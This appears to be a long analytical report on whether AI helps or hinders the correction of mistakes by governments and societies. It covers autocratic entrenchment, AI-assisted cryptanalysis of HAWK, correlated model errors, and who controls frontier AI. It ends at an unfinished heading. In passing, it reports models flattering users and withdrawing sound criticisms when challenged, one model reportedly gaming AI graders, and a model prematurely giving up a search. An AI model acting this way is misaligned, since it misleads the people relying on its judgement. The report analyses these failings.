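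On the other hand, an AI adviser might report bad news that subordinates hide. If news of a failed harvest has to pass through five officials, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on honestly, it reaches the ruler only 17% of the time. An AI adviser that estimates the harvest from satellite images bypasses these officials. It also has no career to protect, and the ruler can consult it in private. Mao, for instance, could have changed course in 1959 on a machine's advice and presented the change as his own idea, without admitting that Peng Dehuai was right.

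This works only if developers can safely build an honest adviser. If a ruler punishes developers whose systems report failures, they have the same reason to flatter him as frightened officials do. They might also flatter him unintentionally, by training the system on answers he has approved.

AI would probably help autocrats most with facts they can measure without anyone's cooperation. For example, satellites can photograph a crop whether or not the farmer is afraid. People's opinions are harder to measure because frightened people hide them, although AI might infer some from what they buy or where they move. Better information would also do little to correct errors of interest, as Acemoglu's example of Stalin shows.

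### Entrenchment

In a democracy, voters can end a mistake by removing the government that made it. An entrenched ruler cannot be removed by election, revolution or most other means. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why AI could make entrenched rule last longer than any past dictatorship. If AI does all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings have little effect. If one power dominates the world, no foreign rival can defeat it. AI systems could also go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

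A ruler's death has been an important way for mistakes to be corrected, as seems to have happened in China and Mozambique. If an AI system had kept applying Mao's instructions after 1976, household farming might never have spread.

In the earlier example, where voters are only slightly better than a coin toss, bad governments hold office 40% of the time, but never for long. Suppose AI makes whoever is in office at some random moment impossible to remove. The country then has a 40% chance of keeping a bad government permanently and a 60% chance of keeping a good one. The expected share of time under bad government is still 40%, but if the country gets a bad one, no later election can remove it.

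In practice, entrenchment would not come at a random moment. 80,000 Hours notes that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. If bad governments are three times as likely as good ones to entrench themselves, the chance of getting stuck with a bad one rises from 40% to 67%. Small risks also add up when nobody can undo the result, so a 1% chance of entrenchment each year becomes a 63% chance over a century.

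A completely secure ruler might behave better than an insecure one. Autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so they might stop if they had nothing to fear. They could also admit mistakes without giving rivals an opening. 80,000 Hours mentions the first possibility but does not find it very convincing. A secure ruler has less reason to hide mistakes but also less reason to look for them, particularly if other people bear the harm. Jones and Olken's results are not encouraging either, since growth depended most on who was in charge where no party or legislature restrained the leader.

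Even a good ruler would have blind spots. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral views of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Both societies had thoughtful leaders, but only later generations, with different people in charge, saw some of what those leaders had missed.

If a government became entrenched in one country, some of its mistakes could still be corrected as long as other countries remained independent. Foreign laboratories continued to study genetics while Lysenko suppressed it in the Soviet Union, and rulers abroad might similarly preserve ideas that an entrenched government had banned. This would not necessarily help the people living under that government, as Vavilov's fate showed.

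### How quickly institutions will change

All three dangers require armies, ministries and companies to reorganise themselves around AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may soon discover new drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a better way to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

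By the same reasoning, a general could not replace an army with AI overnight. Engineers would have to test the weapons, and officers would have to write new procedures. Many of them would notice if one man controlled the new systems, and courts and parliaments would have time to respond.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Because recognising a face has a checkable answer and governing an unhappy province does not, rulers may be able to manage with fewer police officers well before they can manage without able governors.

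But some of the obstacles to adopting AI are the people a ruler would like to stop depending on. Few autocracies have an independent body that can delay a new police computer system the way a medical regulator can delay a new drug. Chinese police forces bought more facial recognition within months of local unrest. This suggests that governments adopt AI faster when it helps them stay in power, although buying software is much easier than automating an army. Competition between countries could also push armies to use AI before they have finished testing it.

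Slow institutions are also slow to protect people. A parliament may need years to pass a law on military AI, and the army may have changed its weapons by then. Kapoor and colleagues accept that existing institutions need serious reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Their argument is strongest against a sudden coup in a well-run democracy, where plotters would have to get many cautious organisations to adopt AI on their terms. It is weaker against the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades and so might be harder to notice. It is least reassuring to people in autocracies, where the police already answer to the ruler and no court can stop them from buying more surveillance cameras.

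## Whether AI helps critics find mistakes or makes everyone err together

Both a government's police and its critics can use AI. Checking an expert's work used to take another expert, who might be expensive, busy or a friend of the first. AI could make these checks cheap and widely available, but AI critics will be much less useful if they flatter the people who consult them or all miss the same mistakes.

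### The flaw in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its supposed sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes how an international team designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was fast and its signatures were only 555 bytes, according to the slides of a talk, *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists it among the nine candidates for a US standard that advanced to a third round of review in May 2026. By then, experts had examined it for about two years.

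*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography set several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview to work on HAWK. The researcher gave mostly non-technical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The copies read earlier papers, ran experiments and messaged one another. After about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, they had an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

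HAWK relies on a hard puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. One copy of Claude rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second copy found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack takes under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

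The designers had proved that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve the puzzle, and *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that this proof is still correct. Their mistake was overestimating how hard the puzzle was.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours later according to a newsletter by the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). The newsletter also reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours. Anthropic had already told the designers about the attack in June.

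The correction was quick mainly because anyone could check the claim. A sceptic could choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovered the key. HAWK's designers had also entered it in a contest meant to find flaws. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it disrupted nothing. The contest had already exposed flaws before AI took part. In an earlier round of standard-setting, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

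The same model's second discovery took much longer to confirm. Claude found a way to speed up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires the attacker to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages of their choosing. Claude found the method in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If AI produces many findings like this, the number of people able to check them will limit how many mistakes get corrected. A flaw in a cipher already in use is even harder to handle, because publishing it could help attackers.

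Claude had also given up in its first runs on AES, on the grounds that such a well-studied cipher had no easy weaknesses left. The researcher had to insist several times that it search for new ideas. If a society used many copies of such a model as critics, they might all leave the most respected designs unexamined.

### Deliberation, fact-checking and forecasting

Most public disputes can't be settled by a direct test, the way running code can show whether it works. Researchers have therefore tried using AI to improve how people argue, while leaving people to judge the result.

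In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine on small groups of people in Britain. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them, so the system could pick the one with the widest support. Members then criticised that statement, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

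The revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms, which a hurried chairman might have ignored. But the system does not check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that a cigarette tax has caused a wave of burglaries, the system may help them write a false statement that they all like.

On the social network X, users can write corrections to misleading posts through a system called Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *Supernotes* (2024), Soham De and colleagues reported that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never get one that passes this test. They used AI to combine the proposed notes on 100 posts into new ones, and people preferred the new note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. X began allowing AI systems to write notes in 2025, but human raters must still approve them in the usual way.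 AI thus produces more criticism, while people with different views judge it. This would offer less protection against shared mistakes if the raters began asking the same AI model which notes to approve.

Forecasts can be checked against what eventually happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI models predict future events. In October 2025, the institute reported an error score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026.

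Cheap AI forecasts could help critics before a decision as well as after it. A newspaper could ask a model how likely an invasion is to succeed within three weeks and publish the answer beside the government's prediction. But averaging several models' forecasts may not remove the errors they share. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found them about as accurate as the combined forecasts of 925 people. The models still leaned towards "yes" although the true answers were almost evenly divided, and adding more models with the same lean would not have corrected it.

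### Judging work that has no answer key

A critic must often judge whether a plan is worth trying before there are results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make this judgment about AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that a Claude model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

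The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing by coin toss 92 times would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The model agreed 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

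These results may understate what models can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could also discuss the proposals with one another, which helped them. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, compared with 68% among confident judgements made afterwards. The test also treats the experts' preferences as correct, though nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

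Models do far better when they can try something and see what happens. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which also mentions doubts about the test and a possible leak of its contents.

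Anthropic has relied on this kind of feedback to automate some safety research. Its automated researchers try to reduce one fault in a model at a time and improve their method over many rounds, while an objective benchmark measures whether each fix has worked. The same work cites a warning that automated research is more dangerous where fallible people have to judge it, because they can miss errors.

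*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well models predict what researchers did, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would have scored badly.

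An AI critic could therefore be very good at noticing that a ministry's crop trial has too few fields, but poor at noticing that the trial is testing the wrong policy. Outsiders who rely on AI might correct many small mistakes in a plan without correcting the central one.

### Flattery and fake critics

A critic who wants to please the person they are criticising is little use, like an autocrat's flattering adviser. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more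 willing to use it again, so competition between AI companies may make the problem worse.

A model that flatters its user can also withdraw criticism it has already made. Claude Fable 5.2 found five flaws in The Algorithmic Bridge's essay *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste*, then withdrew all five when the writer argued back. One anecdote proves little, and the criticisms may have been weak. But a minister who received the same response could not tell whether the criticisms had been wrong or the model had just given way.

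Opponents can use AI to produce criticism that nobody believes. OpenAI has repeatedly announced bans on accounts behind covert influence campaigns. The people running such a campaign could set up a front research centre, hire local staff who do not know whom they work for, and use a chatbot to fake leaked documents. They could also invent journalists and offer AI-written articles to real newspapers under the invented names.

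OpenAI has generally reported little public engagement with the campaigns it found. AI makes text easy to produce, but to be believed, a campaign may still need older means, such as a plausible institution or editors who do not check their contributors. However, OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and it may miss those run by the most skilful operators.

Fake criticism can do harm even if nobody believes it, because reading it takes time away from genuine criticism. Suppose a ministry receives 20 genuine reports of crop failure a month and has time to investigate 20. If someone adds 1,980 convincing fakes and the ministry picks reports at random, it will investigate a genuine one about once every five months. Officials may then stop reading reports from the public, and could justify this by pointing to the number of fakes.

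People have used AI to report both real and imaginary flaws in curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained in 2025 about a flood of AI-written reports of security flaws that did not exist, and in January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. But in the autumn of 2025 a researcher named Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find dozens of genuine faults, which the developers fixed. He had checked the tools' findings before reporting them. Payment had attracted people who gained if a report was right and lost nothing if it was wrong. A small deposit, returned for honest reports, might have deterred many of them, but it would also have deterred some honest critics with little money.

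### Why different models make the same mistakes

People who distrust one AI model can ask another company's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

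Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since people taking an exam also choose the same tempting wrong answers. Even so, replacing weak critics with strong ones could leave fewer independent opinions.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

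Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly picked language model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap doesn't measure error alone. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rejected had little chance of finding a firm that disagreed.

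Firms can end up in this position even when each chooses sensibly. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed why in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. To rank the candidates, a firm can use its own staff, who put the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, or an algorithm that both firms can buy, which does so 59% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate, assuming that a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

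| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.4% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45.8% | 43.6% |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each does worse than if both had relied on their own staff. If the algorithm undervalues an excellent candidate, the first firm passes that person over and the second may do the same, whereas its own staff would have judged the candidate independently.

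The loss in this example is small and would disappear if the algorithm ranked the excellent candidate first 62% of the time. A shared model can therefore be worth using if it is much better than the judgement it replaces. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument that monoculture helps applicants on average, because the applicants firms like get several offers and can choose between them.

Different AI models may also suggest similar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71–82% on a measure of meaning. If models' answers are as similar when people ask for objections to a new tax, many critics may raise the same few objections and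 overlook the rest.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept that models reuse a few metaphors for time. In their test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They add that two answers to the same request will look alike even if they express different ideas, and that Jiang and colleagues did not measure how varied people's answers would be. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare models with people and found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike.

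The problem may be fairly easy to fix. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably made answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues would prefer developers to train models to vary their answers by default, since most users will not know how to ask. Rewording a request can bring out an objection the model would otherwise have left out, but it cannot supply a fact missing from the model's training.

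### When a thousand AI critics amount to one

How much extra critics help depends on whether people count their votes or check their claims. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Besides the shared errors, the weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

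At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but on a test with four options, 15 people guessing at random would include the right answer about as often. A lawyer who could check each suggested answer against the statute would still benefit from having all of them, because checking, unlike voting, makes a group of unreliable critics reliable.

In mathematics, too, Scientific American reports that the best score on a test of research-level problems, six or seven out of ten, went to a system built on ChatGPT that could consult a "council" of rival models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. The council was expensive, and some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. Even copies of a single model can help when they can test an idea, as the second copy did with HAWK after the first had given up.

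Where nobody can test the claims, having many AI critics can give false confidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand critics are only about as good as two independent ones, and if the correlation is 1, they are no better than one. A government could announce that a thousand AI critics had approved its fertiliser ban, when all of them had read the same ministry report and repeated its mistaken estimate of how much compost the country could produce.

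Giving the reviewers different evidence would probably help more than buying the reviews from ten companies. One reviewer could use farmers' soil measurements, another import records, and a third satellite images of earlier harvests. If they disagreed, the ministry would know what to investigate, and a trial in a few districts could show which reviewer was right before the ban applied everywhere.

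## Who controls the most capable AI, and whether it should be in few hands or many

A ministry that wants several independent AI reviewers has few suppliers. In late 2026 the strongest models on sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how far ahead they are.

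### Who controls the frontier

Staying at the frontier, the industry's term for the most capable models, is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings by the AI research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and buyers want more of them than manufacturers can supply.

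Other companies own much of the hardware. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, though not all of it is for AI. Google, which Alphabet owns, can use its own data centres, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the hardware they need.

Each developer decides who may use its models and for what. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were being careful.

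The American government has more control over the most capable AI than most people knew. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, secretly examines unreleased models. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A few executives, along with officials whose reasons the public cannot see, therefore make the most important decisions about frontier AI.

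One of those executives, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power his industry had gained, "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also reports that he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would reduce their fortunes but not their authority over Anthropic's models. An executive's unease may lead to better decisions, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to overrule bad ones.

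### What concentrates control and what spreads it

Companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars and obtain scarce chips have an advantage. AI that does AI research could add to it, because a company can use its best unreleased model to build the next one while its rivals work with weaker tools. Suppose a rival reaches each level of ability six months after the leader. If AI then makes research four times as fast for both, the rival is still six months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in two years.

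Falling prices, however, give more people access to capable AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, an attack like the one on HAWK, which cost about $100,000, would cost about $7,700 after one year and $600 after two. These figures are only illustrative, because Epoch AI measured the cost of benchmark scores, not of long research projects.

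Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

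Releasing a model's weights is the most permanent way to spread AI ability, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Anyone with such a card, whether a critic or a criminal, can keep using a downloaded model whatever the developer or a government later decides.

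### Why cheap access to last year's AI need not spread power

Whether a year-old model is good enough depends on the task. A farmers' association checking a ministry's nitrogen calculations only needs a model that gets them right, even if the ministry has a better one. But a bank using last year's model to defend its computers against an attacker with this year's may be less safe than it was before either of them had AI.

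Lower prices also help the largest buyers. If a university spends $1 million on running a model and a leading developer spends $1 billion, the developer can run a thousand times as many copies. When the price falls 13-fold, each can run 13 times more copies than it could before, so the developer can still run a thousand times as many as the university.

People who rent access to a model also need its owner's continued permission. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski gives an example from 2026. Anthropic had a policy under which it could quietly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Many researchers objected that users would not know, and Anthropic dropped the policy. Criticism worked in this case, but Anthropic decided both to adopt the policy and to drop it.

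Finally, having an excellent AI adviser does not give someone authority. Farmers could have used a cheap model to show that Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban would fail, but only the government could lift it. Cheap AI will therefore probably help outsiders much more with noticing mistakes than with reversing them.

### One or a few supervised projects

Some people who fear misuse or a reckless race want to keep the most capable AI in very few hands. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a start-up could not protect such systems from foreign spies and should not control technology with such military importance. He expected that the American government would have to lead the work. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the unilateralist's curse support a similar conclusion, because each additional developer raises the chance that someone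 releases something irreversible.

Theft is the easiest of these dangers to put into numbers. If five companies each have a 10% chance a year of losing their best model to spies, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will. A single project with the same protection would have a 10% chance. But the spies who had targeted five companies could all target the one project instead. If that raised its risk above 41%, merging the companies would make theft more likely.

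Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on AI-enabled coups, examined the idea for the research organisation Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what this report calls advanced AI. They considered what would happen if all Western efforts to build it became one project and governments banned the rest:

- **Racing.** Western companies would no longer race one another and could spend more time on safety. But China might see the project as a threat and race harder.
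- **Security.** A government could give the project stronger protection than a company could afford, but the project would also be a more tempting target.
- **Concentration of power.** No other Western organisation would have comparable AI, so it would be harder for anyone to resist the people in charge or even find out what they were doing.

Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a single project because they considered its effect on power fairly clear and its effects on racing and security uncertain. Their judgement seems sound, partly because a mistaken merger would be hard to undo. A government can merge several projects later if racing becomes too dangerous, but the leaders of a single project would have the means to resist attempts to break it up.

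This objection is weaker against a few competing projects under one supervisor. The supervisor could stop any of them from releasing a dangerous model, and each project could notice if another made false claims about its model. But the arrangement depends heavily on the supervisor. If officials wrongly reject a useful model in secret, nobody outside can identify what the country has lost.

### Wider access and better defences

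Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he thinks concentrating control is a danger in itself. A few companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but can hardly use the systems built on them. Konwinski writes that "Safety is error correction" and argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

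He thinks openness should have limits, and proposes a research commons, an institution that would give independent scientists access to the best models and enough computing power to work on them, funded by governments, charities and companies. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. Anthropic currently spends $1 billion on computing and infrastructure about every nine days. But critics need much less money than builders, because an outside researcher can test a finished model for hidden faults without paying to train it, if the developer allows access.

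Konwinski compares this choice with the one made by the early internet's designers, who kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them without a company's permission. The comparison supports his claim about innovation better than his claim about power, because a few companies came to dominate search and social media even though the protocols remained open.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the digital currency network Ethereum, focuses on how to make a world with many powerful actors safe. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", deliberately speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. If such defences are good enough, a society can let many people use powerful tools without monitoring everyone who has them.

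Buterin later argued in *Balance of Power* (2025) that two things used to limit large organisations: they became clumsy as they grew, and their knowledge leaked out as employees left and rivals copied them. He says automation weakens the first limit, and companies weaken the second when they sell products that customers can use but cannot study or change. He therefore wants knowledge and control to spread faster, for instance by making it easier for outsiders to build products that work with a dominant company's systems. He also mentions bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

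These proposals would address some causes of concentration without publishing every dangerous model, but Buterin's strategy depends on defenders getting ahead of attackers. Nobody knows whether they can in every field. Replacing the ventilation in a country's schools takes years, for example, while someone can download a model in an afternoon. Where defence is slower than attack, spreading the ability early does harm that later competition cannot repair.

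### Many institutions under a few common rules

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* looks for a middle course in Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric order. It first rejects a more radical decentralisation, in which the communities that AI affects would own their own small models. Nobody has explained who would belong to each community or how to stop an organised minority from speaking for everyone else. The communities would also need somebody to pay for shared computers and enforce technical standards.

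It proposes instead that existing institutions each hold part of the authority over how people use AI. Oncologists learn what is wrong with a cancer tool by using it, so a central regulator cannot know this in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify a clinic that uses an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge the clinic more, and a hospital could buy another product. None of them would need a new law or the developer's consent.

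A higher authority would handle only the few problems that no profession can manage alone, such as protecting the most capable models from theft and deciding which abilities are too dangerous to release. Ostrom found a similar division of responsibility among Spanish farmers. Local associations share out the water in each canal, and disputes between them go to a tribunal that has met in Valencia every Thursday for at least five centuries.

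A reader who commented on the essay noted that Ostrom's farmers wanted the canal to survive because they needed the water, whereas taxi drivers might declare self-driving cars unsafe to protect their jobs. Professional bodies can also err out of self-interest, and each can delay a useful tool in its own field. Having several kinds of institution helps, because an insurer that pays for accidents has reason to welcome a safer car even if taxi drivers do not.

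Cosmos Institute concedes that these institutions would leave frontier AI in few hands. Hospitals can influence which medical products developers sell, but they cannot inspect an unreleased model or tell whether it has tried to break into another company's computers. Someone with access and technical skill therefore has to enforce common rules for the frontier. Cosmos Institute warns against a single rulebook for the whole industry, but for the few dangers that cut across all professions, it is hard to see what else would work.

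### The dispute over weaknesses in encryption

A dispute in December 2026 was an early test of these proposals. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that, unlike HAWK, already protects the internet. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

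The companies had told the government about their findings, limited access to them within their own organisations and kept their methods secret. VandeHei reports that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal the results. It is unclear whether they all did. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the announcement seemed to confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic were still running tests.

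There was a good case for pausing. Security agencies had already told everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, so defenders could act without learning more about the flaws, while each further discovery gave spies something more valuable to steal.

The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, disagreed. She supports careful disclosure, since people need time to repair a system before attackers learn how to break it. But she does not want to slow the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she is not neutral. A few days earlier, another cryptographer, Blaze (2026), had similarly argued that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries.

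The evidence so far favours Goldwasser. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could find them too. The discoveries also led people to act. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward plans to replace their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic method, according to Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

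Most organisations will take longer. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that officials in countries including the United States and Britain aimed to finish the change by the start of 2031. If open models reached the same ability within a year, as they roughly did on general tests in 2025, attackers could have it about three years before that date. Nobody has shown that the same lag applies to cryptography, and attackers would also need a great deal of computing power. But keeping the methods secret probably only delays attacks, and it doesn't protect messages that spies have already collected and will read once they can.

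Secrecy also made it harder to correct mistakes about the danger itself. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes a separate set of Anthropic's findings, about the newer standards. Anthropic showed them privately to several cryptographers and published them on 30 November, after days of alarming rumours. A group of respected experts then reported that the findings did not break any standard in practical use. Knodel thinks people should have waited patiently for the experts' report.

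Nobody could check the unpublished findings in the same way. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that official statements did not name the affected methods and that, as he understood it, the people who knew were sworn to secrecy. One expert tried to infer the flaw from the methods the NSA's guidance singled out. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their systems too fast and break them.

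He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. No one without access to secret files can say. If it did know and kept quiet to read other people's messages, the public lost years in which it could have made the change calmly. That error would have come from the agency's own interests, and better mathematics there would only have made it worse. A single government project would have had the same conflict of interest, and there would have been no outside company to make the discovery independently.

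Immediate publication would have been a mistake too, because it would have shown attackers the method before most people could protect themselves. It therefore seems better to have several independent finders who follow a common disclosure rule. The United States has a process for deciding when to reveal software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. A better rule could require companies to inform a panel of independent cryptographers as well as the government, and set a date by which the panel must publish what users need to know. Goldwasser wants the research community to work with the companies and the security agencies, but most researchers still don't know what the companies found.

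### Outside auditors and the White House accord

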